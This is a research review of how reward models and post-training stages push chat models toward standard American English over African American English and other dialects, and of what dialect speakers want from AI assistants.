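This result shows that the models were worse at telling good replies from bad ones in AAE. It doesn't show a preference for standard English, because both replies in each AAE item were in AAE. In one item, the user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One of the models correctly favoured a refusal when the item was in standard English, but favoured the reply "1234" when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

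The same example points to a problem with the method. The translation tools put phrases such as "deh owner of deh device" into the refusal, but "1234" has no words to translate. The reward model was comparing altered text with unaltered text, so any penalty for the alterations would have favored "1234", the worse reply. In three of the eight failures that Mire and colleagues list, translation left the worse reply unchanged. They don't report how often this happened across the whole benchmark.

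### Standard replies score higher whoever is asking

Mire and colleagues measured preference directly by comparing the scores for the standard and AAE versions of the same text. They report the gaps as Cohen's $d$, which divides the average gap by a standard deviation so that models with different scoring scales can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the table, a positive number means the standard version scored higher.

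| Text | Lowest and highest $d$ | Average of the 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench replies | 0.44 to 1.03 | 0.68 |
| Human-written text with no prompt | −0.65 to 0.34 | −0.07 |
| RewardBench replies to AAE prompts | 0.34 to 0.85 | 0.57 |
| RewardBench replies to standard prompts | 0.39 to 0.96 | 0.62 |

(For the AAE prompts, Mire and colleagues subtract the scores the other way round, so their figures run from −0.34 to −0.85.)

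The last two rows are the most relevant to how an assistant should answer. A reward model might favour standard replies because it scores standard English higher in general, or because it scores replies higher when they match the user's dialect. Both preferences would favour a standard reply to a user who writes standard English. For a user who writes AAE, the first would favour a reply in standard English and the second a reply in AAE.

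This makes it possible to estimate each one. Let $p$ be the advantage of standard English in general and $m$ the advantage of matching the user. The lead of the standard reply is then

$$p + m = 0.62 \quad \text{for standard prompts}, \qquad p - m = 0.57 \quad \text{for AAE prompts}$$

Solving these gives $p \approx 0.59$ and $m \approx 0.03$. The calculation is rough, since each value of $d$ has its own standard deviation, but $p$ is clearly much larger than $m$, so almost all of the penalty is associated with the dialect of the reply rather than a mismatch with the user's dialect. Matching did have some effect, since in 13 of the 17 models the standard reply had a bigger lead when the prompt was also standard.

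AAE replies did hardly any better with AAE users than with users who wrote standard English. If labellers had rewarded replies in the user's dialect, the difference should have been large. Few people would object to the result for standard prompts alone, because someone who writes standard English might reasonably find a reply in AAE strange.

Training a chat model on these scores would push it toward replies in standard American English for everyone. It is unclear how far, because the formula for the best possible model uses the gap in raw reward, and $d$ has been rescaled. A $d$ of 0.6 could correspond to a large raw gap in one reward model and a tiny one in another.

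### Dialect or odd text?

The rewritten replies are often strange. In one item, the task is to divide 45 by 9, and the AAE version of the correct answer is "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." Elsewhere, *diversity* becomes "divusity" and *euthanize* becomes "ufenize". A labeller, even one who speaks AAE, could mark these replies down without having anything against the dialect. As noted earlier, AAE-speaking students rated the respelling tool's output as only middling for naturalness. Mire and colleagues applied both tools to every item, so their results don't separate the effect of grammar from that of spelling.

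Reward models are also sensitive to changes that have nothing to do with dialect. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which reply is better, such as adding typos or spaces around punctuation. When a language model paraphrased the prompt and both replies, a reward model they had trained in the usual way lost 5.0 points of accuracy on ordinary chat items, 6.6 on harder ones and 11.8 on safety items.

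The average loss of 4 points in AAE is no bigger than these. The comparison is loose, because the reward models and the selection of items were different, but rewording alone could cause a drop of that size. Rewording explains the preference results less well. It might make a reward model's choices more random, but there is no obvious reason for it to push all 17 models in the same direction, as bad spelling might.

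The 2,365 human-written pairs were made without the spelling tool. Of these, 2,019 are AAE tweets that crowdworkers rewrote in standard English. The other 346 come from online sources and transcribed speech, and AAE speakers helped produce the matching versions. Six reward models scored the standard versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. Among the 12 conventional reward models, five favoured standard English and five favoured AAE. Four of the five DPO models favoured AAE, and three of those had the strongest preference for AAE of all the models.

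This is good evidence against a uniform penalty for AAE, but it isn't a fair test of replies either. Tweets aren't much like an assistant's answers, and Mire and colleagues had to leave the prompt blank, whereas reward models normally score a reply together with its prompt. In most of the pairs, the AAE text is the original and the standard English text is the rewrite, so any stiffness from the rewriting would count against standard English here, whereas on RewardBench it counts against AAE.

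Mire and colleagues also scored each text with a classifier that estimates how closely its language resembles that of Black American Twitter users. On the human-written set, nine of the 17 reward models gave lower scores to texts that looked more like AAE. They think this partly reconciles the two sets of results. But this measure compares tweets on different subjects, so the lower scores could reflect a tweet's topic rather than its dialect.

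The classifier is more useful for checking the rewritten text. It gave the better replies in RewardBench an average AAE score of 0.06 before translation and 0.10 afterwards, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAE. So the rewritten replies are odd, but not much like the AAE that people write on Twitter. Some of the difference must come from subject matter and format, since tweets rarely discuss topics like identity theft in numbered paragraphs.

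Rule-made text could also understate the problem by leaving out much of what makes AAE distinctive. Researchers at York University and several other institutions make this argument in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), citing earlier comparisons of synthetic and real AAE. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash translate 17,479 real AAE tweets into standard English and split both versions of each tweet into an opening and a continuation. They tested six open language models with 14 to 70 billion parameters.

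All six models assigned the standard continuation a higher probability, even after an AAE opening. The effect was strongest in tweets with constructions such as "ain't nobody", which suggests that grammar matters as well as spelling. But when the researchers asked the models to choose the better continuation, the answers varied. After an AAE opening, Phi-4 chose the standard continuation 59.9 percent of the time, while Gemma 3 chose the AAE one 63.4 percent.

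A reward model could inherit these expectations from the language model it is built on, but this evidence doesn't show that it does. An improbable continuation isn't necessarily a bad one, and another model's translation may be especially easy for a language model to predict. The tweets do make it harder to attribute the whole result to invented spellings.

Reward models may also have been trained on very little AAE. Mire and colleagues sampled up to 30,000 examples from each public dataset used to train 13 of their models. The average AAE scores for the 13 models' data ranged from 0.05 to 0.08, about the same as for the untranslated RewardBench replies. A model trained on so little AAE might treat it as a sign of low quality, because most of the unusual spelling and grammar in its training data came from careless writing. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by adding AAE to the preference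 data and retraining the reward model.

### Changing the question instead of the reply

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), a more recent study, seems at first to contradict these results. Yang tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found only small dialect preferences, which changed direction from task to task. The test used 1,200 problems in algorithms, logic, mathematics and planning. AAE speakers had rewritten the standard English problems for an earlier benchmark, so the AAE was not generated by rules.

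Yang gave each of the ten reward models the same correct answer to a problem, once with the problem in standard English and once with it in AAE. On average, the models scored the answer 0.43 higher when an algorithm problem was in standard English. When the problem was in AAE, they scored the answer 0.08 higher for logic and 0.14 higher for planning. Scores for mathematics did not differ significantly. None of these gaps had an effect size ($d$) above 0.25.

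The average hides some larger differences between models. Five reward models gave significantly higher scores when the problem was in standard English, three when it was in AAE, and two showed no significant gap. Yang's figures imply values of $d$ up to about 0.4 for individual models. Two of the models came from the Allen Institute for AI and were built on Llama 3.1 8B. The one built on the pretrained version gave higher scores when the problem was in standard English, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version gave higher scores when it was in AAE.

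This is consistent with the findings of Mire and colleagues, because Yang changed the dialect of the question, while Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the reply. A reward model could treat users of both dialects alike and still score replies in standard English higher. Yang's test would not detect this because it includes no AAE replies.

Suppose a reward model takes half a point off every reply to an AAE question. All the replies lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change, and the deduction cancels out in the formula for the best possible model. A gap like the ones Yang measured therefore doesn't directly train a chat model to answer in one dialect or the other. The gap would matter if a developer used the scores to compare conversations, for example to decide which ones to keep as training data.

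Yang also scored single tokens, which are words or parts of words, as replies to the prompt "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Some tokens, such as *wanna* and *lil*, appeared only in the dialect texts, and others, such as *Calculate* and *regardless*, appeared only in the standard ones. The dialect tokens scored higher on average, with a $d$ of 0.27 across five dialects and 0.24 for AAE alone.

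This counts against the simplest explanation of the penalty, that reward models mark down dialect words wherever they appear. But the models may not be rewarding dialect itself. *Calculate* is a peculiar answer to the question, and the two lists differ in meaning and formality as well as dialect. A word like *lil* might score well because it sounds friendly, but badly in medical advice.

### When a model compares two texts

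When a language model labels replies, it may treat dialect differently depending on whether it sees them together or separately. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* with Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model from OpenAI. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets that make up most of the human-written set above.

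The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. They rated the tweets either one at a time or in pairs, with each AAE tweet next to its standard version. Even with single tweets, all three models tended to give the AAE versions worse ratings. The largest gaps were for traits such as articulation, where $d$ was between 0.59 and 0.69.

The gaps generally grew when the models saw both tweets. For DeepSeek-V3, $d$ rose by about 52 percent on average. These are some of its average ratings in that condition:

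| Trait | Standard tweet | AAE tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.31 | 1.83 |
| Sophistication | 2.52 | 1.57 |
| Intelligence | 2.89 | 2.30 |
| Incoherence | 1.84 | 3.24 |
| Determination | 3.03 | 3.00 |

The effect is less general than the title suggests. When Kondapally and colleagues tested other versions of Llama, showing them both tweets together did not consistently widen the gap. Llama 3.1 8B also refused to rate about 40 percent of single tweets but only 11 percent of pairs, so its two sets of ratings cover different tweets. DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model almost never refused.

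The pairs also differ in more than dialect. One AAE tweet ends "its about to go down nite nite", and the standard version adds the apostrophe, changes the spelling and breaks the text into sentences. One model gave the AAE tweet 5 out of 5 for incoherence and the standard version 2, while rating them equally intelligent. Missing punctuation may account for part of the gap in incoherence scores.

Other biases also seem to grow when a model compares texts directly. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that model judges favour long-winded and authoritative answers, and do so more strongly when they compare two answers than when they score each one alone. Superficial differences between two texts are the easiest to notice, and dialect is a superficial difference that shows in every sentence.

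If the same thing happens with assistants' replies, a model that labels preferences by comparing replies would be more biased against dialect than one that scores each reply alone. A reward model trained on the labels from comparisons would apply that bias even though it scores replies one at a time. Developers could reduce the risk by having the labelling model assess each reply separately before choosing, roughly as Jeong and colleagues propose for judges in general.

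This is still a prediction, because Kondapally and colleagues asked about the traits of tweets and did not ask which of two replies was more helpful. The answers to those two questions can differ. The reward models that Mire and colleagues studied had no consistent preference on largely the same tweets.

### What a decisive test needs

Mire and colleagues call for pairs of AAE and standard texts written by AAE speakers in the format of real preference data. Yang also wants parallel texts from native speakers instead of translation rules. This would mean collecting real questions from AAE speakers and having people fluent in both varieties answer each question once in AAE and once in standard English. The two replies should have the same advice, length, layout and formality. Writers should start with the AAE reply for half of the pairs and the standard reply for the other half, so that neither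 variety always gets the stiffer translation.

Speakers of the variety would then need to judge the replies. They could discard any that sound fake, and their choices would provide a standard for judging the reward models. If AAE speakers chose the standard reply 70 percent of the time, a reward model that did the same would be reflecting their preferences. If they were evenly split and the reward model nearly always favoured the standard reply, the case for bias would be much stronger. Having ordinary labellers judge the same pairs would show whether the bias was already in the human choices.

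The test should include questions in standard English, to separate a general preference for standard English from a preference for matching the user. It also needs standard English replies with about as many harmless oddities, such as respelled words, as the AAE replies have dialect features. If those replies lost as many points as the AAE replies did, the unfamiliarity of the text would be enough to explain the lower scores.

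Testing a single reward model would take only about 200 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a $d$ of 0.2, although a $d$ of 0.05 would take about 3,100. Researchers should also publish the raw score gaps, so that anyone could combine them with the settings of a training run to estimate how much rarer AAE replies would become.

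## At which training stage do replies become standard?

Open models mostly stop matching their users' English during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before preference training. Preference training then removes much of the remaining matching. The pattern is clearest for British spelling. In most tests, the models hardly matched African American English (AAE) even before SFT, so later training had little to remove.

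The best evidence comes from Kou and colleagues, who followed ten families of open models through every released stage of training. Reward models can show what preference training is likely to encourage, but finding out what changed in a model's replies requires comparing them before and after a stage.

### How the study measured matching

Kou and colleagues wrote 287 requests for things such as advice, explanations, opinions and creative writing. Each request has versions in Standard American English and six other varieties (British, Australian, Appalachian and African American English, Singlish, and Nigerian Pidgin), as well as the informal and formal versions described earlier. Nine of the ten model families are OLMo and Tülu models from the Allen Institute for AI, and the tenth is Zephyr, from Hugging Face. For seven of the ten families, the study includes the base model, which has only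 been pretrained.

The main measure is the convergence ratio. For each dialect feature, software counts the places where a text uses the dialect form and the places where it could have done so but uses the standard form. The density $D$ is the dialect forms' share of the total. For AAE, the ratio is

$$\frac{D(\text{replies to AAE requests}) - D(\text{replies to standard requests})}{D(\text{AAE requests}) - D(\text{standard requests})}$$

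Suppose (with invented numbers) that the AAE requests use AAE forms in 60 percent of the possible places and the standard requests in none. If the replies to the AAE requests use them in 4 percent and the replies to the standard requests in 1 percent, the ratio is (4 − 1)/(60 − 0), or 0.05. A ratio of 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means that they don't differ at all. A typical reply has too few possible places for British spelling, Singlish or Nigerian Pidgin forms, so the study counts those per 100 words instead.

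The software ignores quotations and any run of four words that also appears in the request, because an assistant might copy the user's dialect when restating the problem ("You mention your sister, who keep dragging me to the movies") and then write everything else in standard English. Excluding copied words made little difference. For OLMo-2-7B after preference training, counting them raises the British ratio from 0.058 to 0.066 and leaves the AAE ratio at 0.001.

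The list of AAE features is more of a limitation. It covers *ain't*, *y'all*, *finna* and *gon*, double negatives, and *done* for completed actions ("she done told you"). It leaves out verbs without *-s* and sentences without *is* or *are*, because the software wrongly detected these in more than half of at least one model's replies to standard requests. In the theater message, the list therefore counts *y'all* but not *keep*, and a reply that dropped *-s* from every verb but had no other AAE features would score zero.

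The software also makes mistakes with the features it does count. A panel of annotators confirmed only 6 of the 14 dialect forms the software had found in finished models' ordinary replies. False double negatives were about as common in replies to standard requests as in replies to dialect requests, so the subtraction in the formula removes most of the error.

### British spelling fades in two steps

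OLMo-2-7B's ratio for British spelling was 0.171 in the base model, 0.120 after SFT and 0.058 after preference training with DPO. The last stage, reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks (RLVR), left it at 0.060. The other families with a base model mostly follow the same course:

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.166 | 0.078 | 0.059 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 |
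| OLMo-2-13B | 0.179 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.091 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.129 | 0.121 | 0.099 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.193 | 0.125 | 0.066 |
| Average | 0.169 | 0.105 | 0.071 |

On average, about 65 percent of the fall happened during SFT and 35 percent during DPO, but the split varied a lot between models. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the whole fall happened during SFT. In OLMo-3-7B, the fall was much smaller, and nearly three quarters of it happened during DPO.

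SFT's share of the shift is less certain than DPO's, because base models and chat models need different kinds of prompt, and the prompt affects the result. Kou and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt on six base models, and British spelling fell at SFT under all three in only three of the models. The prompt format stays the same between SFT and DPO, so that comparison is more reliable.

Replies also largely stopped matching users' informality after DPO. The ratio for informal Standard English fell in all ten model families, for example from 0.039 to 0.009 in OLMo-2-7B. Replies still matched formal requests, with a ratio of 0.141 for the same model after DPO.

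In a quite different test, *The One-Word Census* (2026) put 96 short prompts to several OLMo and Tülu models and compared their answers with those of 105 other models. These answers, too, became much more conventional at SFT, and they changed little afterwards. When the prompt was "Pick a word", the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never picked *serendipity*, the SFT version picked it 14 percent of the time, and the DPO version picked it 7 percent of the time. Part of the change at SFT, both here and in the dialect results, comes from the model learning to answer at all.

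However, the balance between the stages isn't fixed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much the meaning of Olmo 3's answers varied. A version fine-tuned on the output of two reasoning models lost 62 percent of the base model's variety at SFT and 4 percent at DPO, while a version trained on broader data lost 38 percent at SFT and 23 percent at DPO.

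### How much AAE was there to lose?

The answer depends on how the base model is prompted. The three options were to give it the request with nothing else, to put the request in the later chat model's format, or to present it as part of a transcript of a conversation between a user and "a helpful assistant". These are the ratios for OLMo-2-7B:

| | Base, request alone | Base, chat format | Base, transcript | After SFT | After DPO |
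|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | 0.136 | 0.174 | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 |
| Rule-made AAE | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| AAE tweets | 0.080 | 0.150 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Singlish | 0.051 | 0.055 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The row for tweets comes from a smaller check. Software produced the dialect requests in the main study, so Kou and colleagues also used 225 real AAE tweets with human translations into standard English. In the chat format, the base model matched the dialect of the tweets about as strongly as it matched British spelling.

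Base models can match AAE when they are free to continue in the user's voice. A model given only the request may well be continuing the user's message instead of answering it. In the transcript, where the prompt makes clear that an assistant is speaking, the AAE disappears but the British spelling stays. This suggests that the model had already learned from its pretraining text that assistants don't write AAE. The explanation is tentative because the three prompts also differ in other ways.

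Base models in general also predict AAE less well than standard English. Yang measured how well nine of them predicted the same reasoning problems in each variety. The average gap was 0.56 natural-log units per token, so the models gave a typical token in the AAE version a little over half the probability they gave one in the standard version.

In every test, replies had almost stopped matching the user's dialect by the end of SFT. For example, the SFT version of OLMo-2-1B, which had seen no preference data, answered the AAE version of the theater message with "I'm sorry to hear about your financial situation, but I'm here to help!" and a list of tips in standard English. DPO changed the wording of that advice, but the SFT reply already contained no dialect.

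### Models that can write AAE but don't

Training didn't remove the models' ability to produce features of African American English (AAE). Kou and colleagues told three models that the user writes in AAE and asked them to reply in the same variety. OLMo-2-7B then used AAE features at 57 percent of the rate in real AAE tweets, compared with 0.9 percent by default. Tülu-3-8B reached 59 percent and OLMo-3-7B 41 percent. These figures measure how often the features appear, so a reply could score well and still sound fake.

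A vaguer instruction to "match the user's style and register" had little effect on OLMo-2-7B, raising its British ratio from 0.058 to 0.104 but its AAE ratio only from 0.001 to 0.003.

Yang trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of nine chat models, taken just before they answered, to predict whether a problem was in African American English or standard English. The classifiers were right at least 99 percent of the time. The activations therefore contain information about the dialect when the model starts its answer, though this doesn't show that the model uses it.

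Commercial chatbots complicate the picture. In October 2026, Kou and colleagues sent 100 of the requests to five of them, none of which is its company's newest model today:

| Chatbot | Informal | British spelling | AAE | Singlish | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 0.053 | 0.187 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.022 | 0.207 | −0.003 | 0.020 | 0.148 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.013 | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.189 |
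| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.037 | 0.190 | 0.009 | 0.078 | 0.385 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.012 | 0.191 | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.502 |

All five chatbots answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin, and Kimi's replies were halfway to Pidgin. By contrast, no open model scored above 0.046 for Pidgin after preference training. Four of the five chatbots also matched British spelling about as well as the open base models do, so their training, whatever it was, either preserved that matching or restored it.

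Pidgin has as little prestige as AAE in the study's ranking, so low prestige can't be the whole reason chatbots avoid a variety. They may treat Pidgin as a separate language, as many linguists do, and answer in it for the same reason they answer French in French. AAE is close enough to standard English that a model could process it as standard English with mistakes. Nobody has tested this, and the companies' training data are private.

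### What the preference updates favoured

Two models can give every user the same standard reply and still have learned different things about different users. To look for such differences, Kou and colleagues compared the probabilities of paired replies before and after each training stage. The replies in each pair had the same content, but one was in the user's variety and the other was in standard English.

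Let $\hat r(x,y)$ be the amount by which a stage raised the log probability of reply $y$ to request $x$, divided by the number of tokens in the reply. For DPO this is closely related to the implicit reward. The stage's push toward the dialect reply is

$$G(x) = \hat r(x, y_{\text{dialect}}) - \hat r(x, y_{\text{standard}})$$

and the matching bonus is the difference between that push for a dialect speaker and for a standard speaker:

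$$\text{matching bonus} = G(x_{\text{dialect}}) - G(x_{\text{standard}})$$

Suppose an update lowers the AAE reply relative to the standard one by 0.03 per token when the request is in standard English and by 0.05 when it is in AAE. The bonus is then −0.02. The update has made *who keep dragging you* less likely for everyone, especially users who write in AAE.

The bonus measures only the effect of matching the user's dialect. If an update penalized AAE replies equally whoever was asking, the penalty would cancel out of the bonus. In Mire and colleagues' reward-model scores, that general penalty was far larger than any effect of matching, so the bonus leaves out what may be the main part of the push toward standard English.

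The table shows the bonuses for the DPO stage, multiplied by 100. The "raw contrast" is the average bonus for British and Australian spelling minus the average for AAE and Singlish.

| Model | British | AAE | Singlish | Raw contrast | Adjusted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.2 | −1.8 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.2 | −2.1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
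| OLMo-2-32B | 1.7 | 2.0 | 7.1 | −3.1 | 1.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | −1.4 | −2.6 | −2.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 1.9 | −1.3 | −0.4 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Tülu-2-7B | 0.0 | −1.1 | −1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Tülu-2-13B | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.9 | −1.8 | −2.3 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.0 | −1.4 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The adjusted contrast accounts for each reply's length and how likely it was before DPO. It is positive in all ten families, so in relative terms every update favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish. In most families the British bonus is close to zero, and the contrast comes mainly from the negative bonus for AAE.

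These per-token numbers are tiny, but they add up over a reply. For OLMo-2-7B, −0.018 per token comes to −1.8 over 100 tokens. DPO therefore cut the odds of the AAE version, relative to the standard one, by a factor about six times as large for AAE users as for standard users.

DPO could favour matching British spelling even though British spelling became rarer in the replies. Suppose a model uses British forms 20 percent of the time for British users and 5 percent for Americans, and training cuts these rates to 10 and 2 percent. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 15 percentage points to 8, which lowers the convergence ratio. But the odds of a British form were 4.8 times as high for British users as for Americans before training and are 5.4 times as high after it, which gives a positive bonus.

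The preference data contain little that could have taught this directly. The software found AAE or Singlish grammar in 0.81 percent of the prompts for OLMo-2-7B and 0.64 percent for Tülu-3, and many of those hits are probably false. Where it found AAE in a prompt, the winning and losing replies contained almost exactly the same amount of AAE overall, and the amounts were tied in 87 percent of cases. These models, at least, probably did not learn to avoid AAE during DPO from judges who marked down replies containing it. More likely, what they learned from standard English prompts carried over to users who write in other dialects.

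### How far to trust the selective update

Kou and colleagues registered their predictions before the main runs, and several were wrong. They expected preference training to widen the gap between how well models match prestige or register cues and how well they match stigmatized varieties. Instead, the gap narrowed in all ten model families. In OLMo-2-7B, it fell from 0.230 in the base model to 0.141 after SFT and 0.087 after DPO, as matching of British spelling and informality fell toward the existing level for AAE. Matching was higher for more prestigious varieties, but this was already true of the base models.

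They also predicted that dialect speakers would get more formal replies than equally informal users of standard English, but across the whole set, replies to dialect speakers after DPO were slightly less formal, if anything. The theater replies do seem to fit the prediction, since the AAE user got "a delicate balance" and the standard user got "a bit tricky".

The contrast in the table comes from a more sensitive test that the researchers added after registering their planned analysis. They fitted it to each family separately after seeing the results for OLMo-2-32B. The registered analysis used a statistical model that treats the varieties as a sample from a larger population. It gave a positive effect of prestige in nine of the ten families, but the effect was clearly above zero in only two, and the pooled estimate was 0.006, with a plausible range of −0.030 to 0.041. With only four varieties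 in the comparison, that model had little power to detect an effect.

OLMo-2-32B is the only family where the raw contrast reverses. Its DPO stage raised the probability of replies that were unlikely under the SFT model, far more than any other update did, and dialect replies gained the most because they are unlikely. The adjustment removes this effect and makes the contrast positive again. The adjusted contrast is better for testing whether varieties fare differently once rarity is set aside, but the raw contrast is better for describing what the update did to these replies, since rarity is part of what it means for a dialect to be missing from the training data. OLMo-2-32B's ratio for Singlish did rise slightly at DPO, from 0.007 to 0.012, as the raw contrast would suggest.

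The selectivity appears in SFT as well as in preference training. In all four model families where the researchers could run the same test on the SFT stage, the adjusted contrast was positive. In OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, the raw contrast was larger at SFT than at DPO.

Even a solid contrast wouldn't show that prestige is the cause, because, as noted earlier, it compares British spellings with dialect grammar. Singlish particles and British spellings are both matters of individual words, yet their bonuses had opposite signs in seven of the ten families, which is weak evidence against a pure grammar effect. But adding *lah* to a sentence is a different kind of change from respelling a word, and British spelling is also far more common in pretraining text. A better test would compare British grammar with AAE grammar, or two sets of spellings that differ in prestige but are equally common.

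### Understanding a dialect is a separate skill

Ryan and colleagues also traced a dialect gap through training and found that most of it appeared at SFT. They used transcripts of a game like Taboo, in which one player describes a secret word without using certain obvious clues and the other tries to guess it. The players spoke US, Indian or Nigerian English. Each transcript stopped just before the right guess, and the model had to supply the word.

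The base models were only about 5 to 8 percent accurate, with a gap of about one percentage point between dialects. Supervised fine-tuning of Mistral, a step in making Zephyr, raised accuracy by 29.3 points for US English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Preference training changed accuracy much less, although it gave Zephyr a further significant gain in US English alone. Among the finished models, the largest gap between dialects was 17.1 points.

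SFT may have revealed part of this gap instead of creating it, because a model that gets more than nine in ten answers wrong can't do much worse in one dialect than in another. The players in each country also had different conversations, so some clues may have been harder for a model trained on American text.

The test measures comprehension, and the answer is a single word whatever the dialect. A model could understand Nigerian English perfectly and still reply in standard American English, or misunderstand the question and reply in fluent Pidgin. The results agree with Kou and colleagues about SFT, which is suggestive, but they don't show when replies become standard.

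### Close matching of style, little matching of dialect

Other research seems to show the opposite, that language models copy their users too much. Blevins and colleagues had 16 Gemma and Llama models take over one speaker's part in everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, and compared their replies with the original speaker's. In 79 percent of comparisons, the models reused more of the previous turn's words than the human had. In 62 percent, they matched its length more closely. The instruction-tuned versions generally matched less, but they repeated more names.

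Real conversations show the same thing. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) analysed ChatGPT logs in eight languages from the GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 era. It measured how much more likely each side was to use a type of word when the other side had just used it. In English, ChatGPT was 21 percentage points more likely than usual to use a negative word after the user did, while users were only 8 points more likely to use one after ChatGPT did. For common nouns with at least one synonym, the averages were 44 points for ChatGPT and 14 for users, compared with 10 to 13 for people talking to other people. Some of this must come from ChatGPT's job, since it is hard to answer a question about a budget without saying *budget*.

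The usual function-word measures of style can't detect the loss of a dialect. Suppose a user writes "My boss didn't tell nobody", and the assistant answers, "If your boss didn't tell anyone, ask for the new budget in writing." The reply matches the user's noun and negative verb, so it scores well on style, even though it drops the double negative. When Kou and colleagues applied these measures to the replies in their own study, the scores differed by less than 0.04 between varieties and between training stages.

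So a chatbot can closely follow a user's topic, words and sentence types while replying in standard English. The two lines of research agree that models match users less after post-training than before it. The ChatGPT logs can't show which stage is responsible, because they come only from finished models.

### How much of the default comes from preference training?

For British spelling, preference training accounts for roughly a third of the matching that open models lose after pretraining, though the share varies widely between model families. For informality, it has a consistent effect, but its share can't be determined because the starting point depends so much on the prompt. For AAE, it accounts for almost none of the visible change, since replies were already standard when it began. It may still make that default harder to shift, as the mostly negative bonuses for AAE suggest.

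These shares could understate the influence of preference training on the field as a whole. Developers often build SFT data from the replies of existing chatbots. Tülu 2's data include ChatGPT conversations and answers from GPT-4, for example, and Olmo 3's instruction data draw on three GPT models. Those chatbots had already been through preference training, so a new model that learns standard English by imitating them may be picking up the effects of that training. Separating these effects from those of SFT itself would require fine-tuning one copy of a base model on replies written by people and another on a preference-trained chatbot's replies to the same prompts, then comparing how much dialect matching each copy loses.

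## What do dialect speakers want from an assistant?

Most of the evidence comes from Black Americans. In surveys, they tend to want standard English for formal tasks, are more open to AAE in casual ones, and often want to choose the variety themselves. When AAE speakers compared written replies in the two varieties, they mostly preferred the standard ones. But language models wrote the AAE in those experiments, and some of it was bad, so it is hard to say how people would feel about good AAE.

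### Seven situations

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which English an AI tool should produce in seven situations. Respondents could say it should always use AAE, always use standard English, detect the user's variety and adapt to it, or offer a switch. They could also have no preference as long as the tool worked.

| Situation | Always standard | User's switch | Detect and adapt | Always AAE | No preference |
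|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email autocomplete | 72 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Customer service chatbot | 43 | 22 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| Educational avatar | 40 | 36 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Professional assistant | 35 | 39 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Personal assistant | 30 | 35 | 21 | 13 | 5 |
| Household assistant | 27 | 32 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| Text-message autocomplete | 22 | 34 | 34 | 7 | 7 |

Email is the only situation where more than half of the respondents agreed. Seventy-two people wanted email autocomplete to stick to standard English, but only 22 wanted that for text messages. Both tools finish the user's own sentences, but the readers differ, since texts mostly go to friends and family.

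The theater message from the start is closest to the "personal assistant" row. Thirty-four people chose options that would have the assistant answer it in AAE without being asked (detection or always AAE), 30 wanted standard English regardless, and 35 wanted a switch. That is roughly an even three-way split, given that each share could easily be off by nine percentage points in a sample this small.

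The switch is slightly hard to interpret as an answer, because someone who picks it wants AAE to be available, perhaps for other people, but hasn't said what the assistant should do by default. If the switch counts as openness to AAE, 69 of the 104 respondents were open to it from a personal assistant, compared with 29 for email.

### Do they accept the AAE that models write?

Another 228 Black Americans judged short continuations of interviews with Black speakers and of AAE tweets, without knowing which were the human originals and which were written by a model. Sandoval and colleagues had shown the models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 and Mixtral, all old now) a few real examples and told them to write in AAE. In the table, 2 means strong agreement and −2 means strong disagreement.

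| Continuation | Has AAE features | Sounds like a Black American | Mocks AAE | Would offend me from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, human | 0.18 | 0.39 | −0.88 | −0.78 |
| Interview, GPT | 1.18 | 1.01 | −0.57 | −0.86 |
| Tweet, human | −0.57 | −0.30 | −0.79 | −0.96 |
| Tweet, GPT | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| Tweet, Llama | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.07 |

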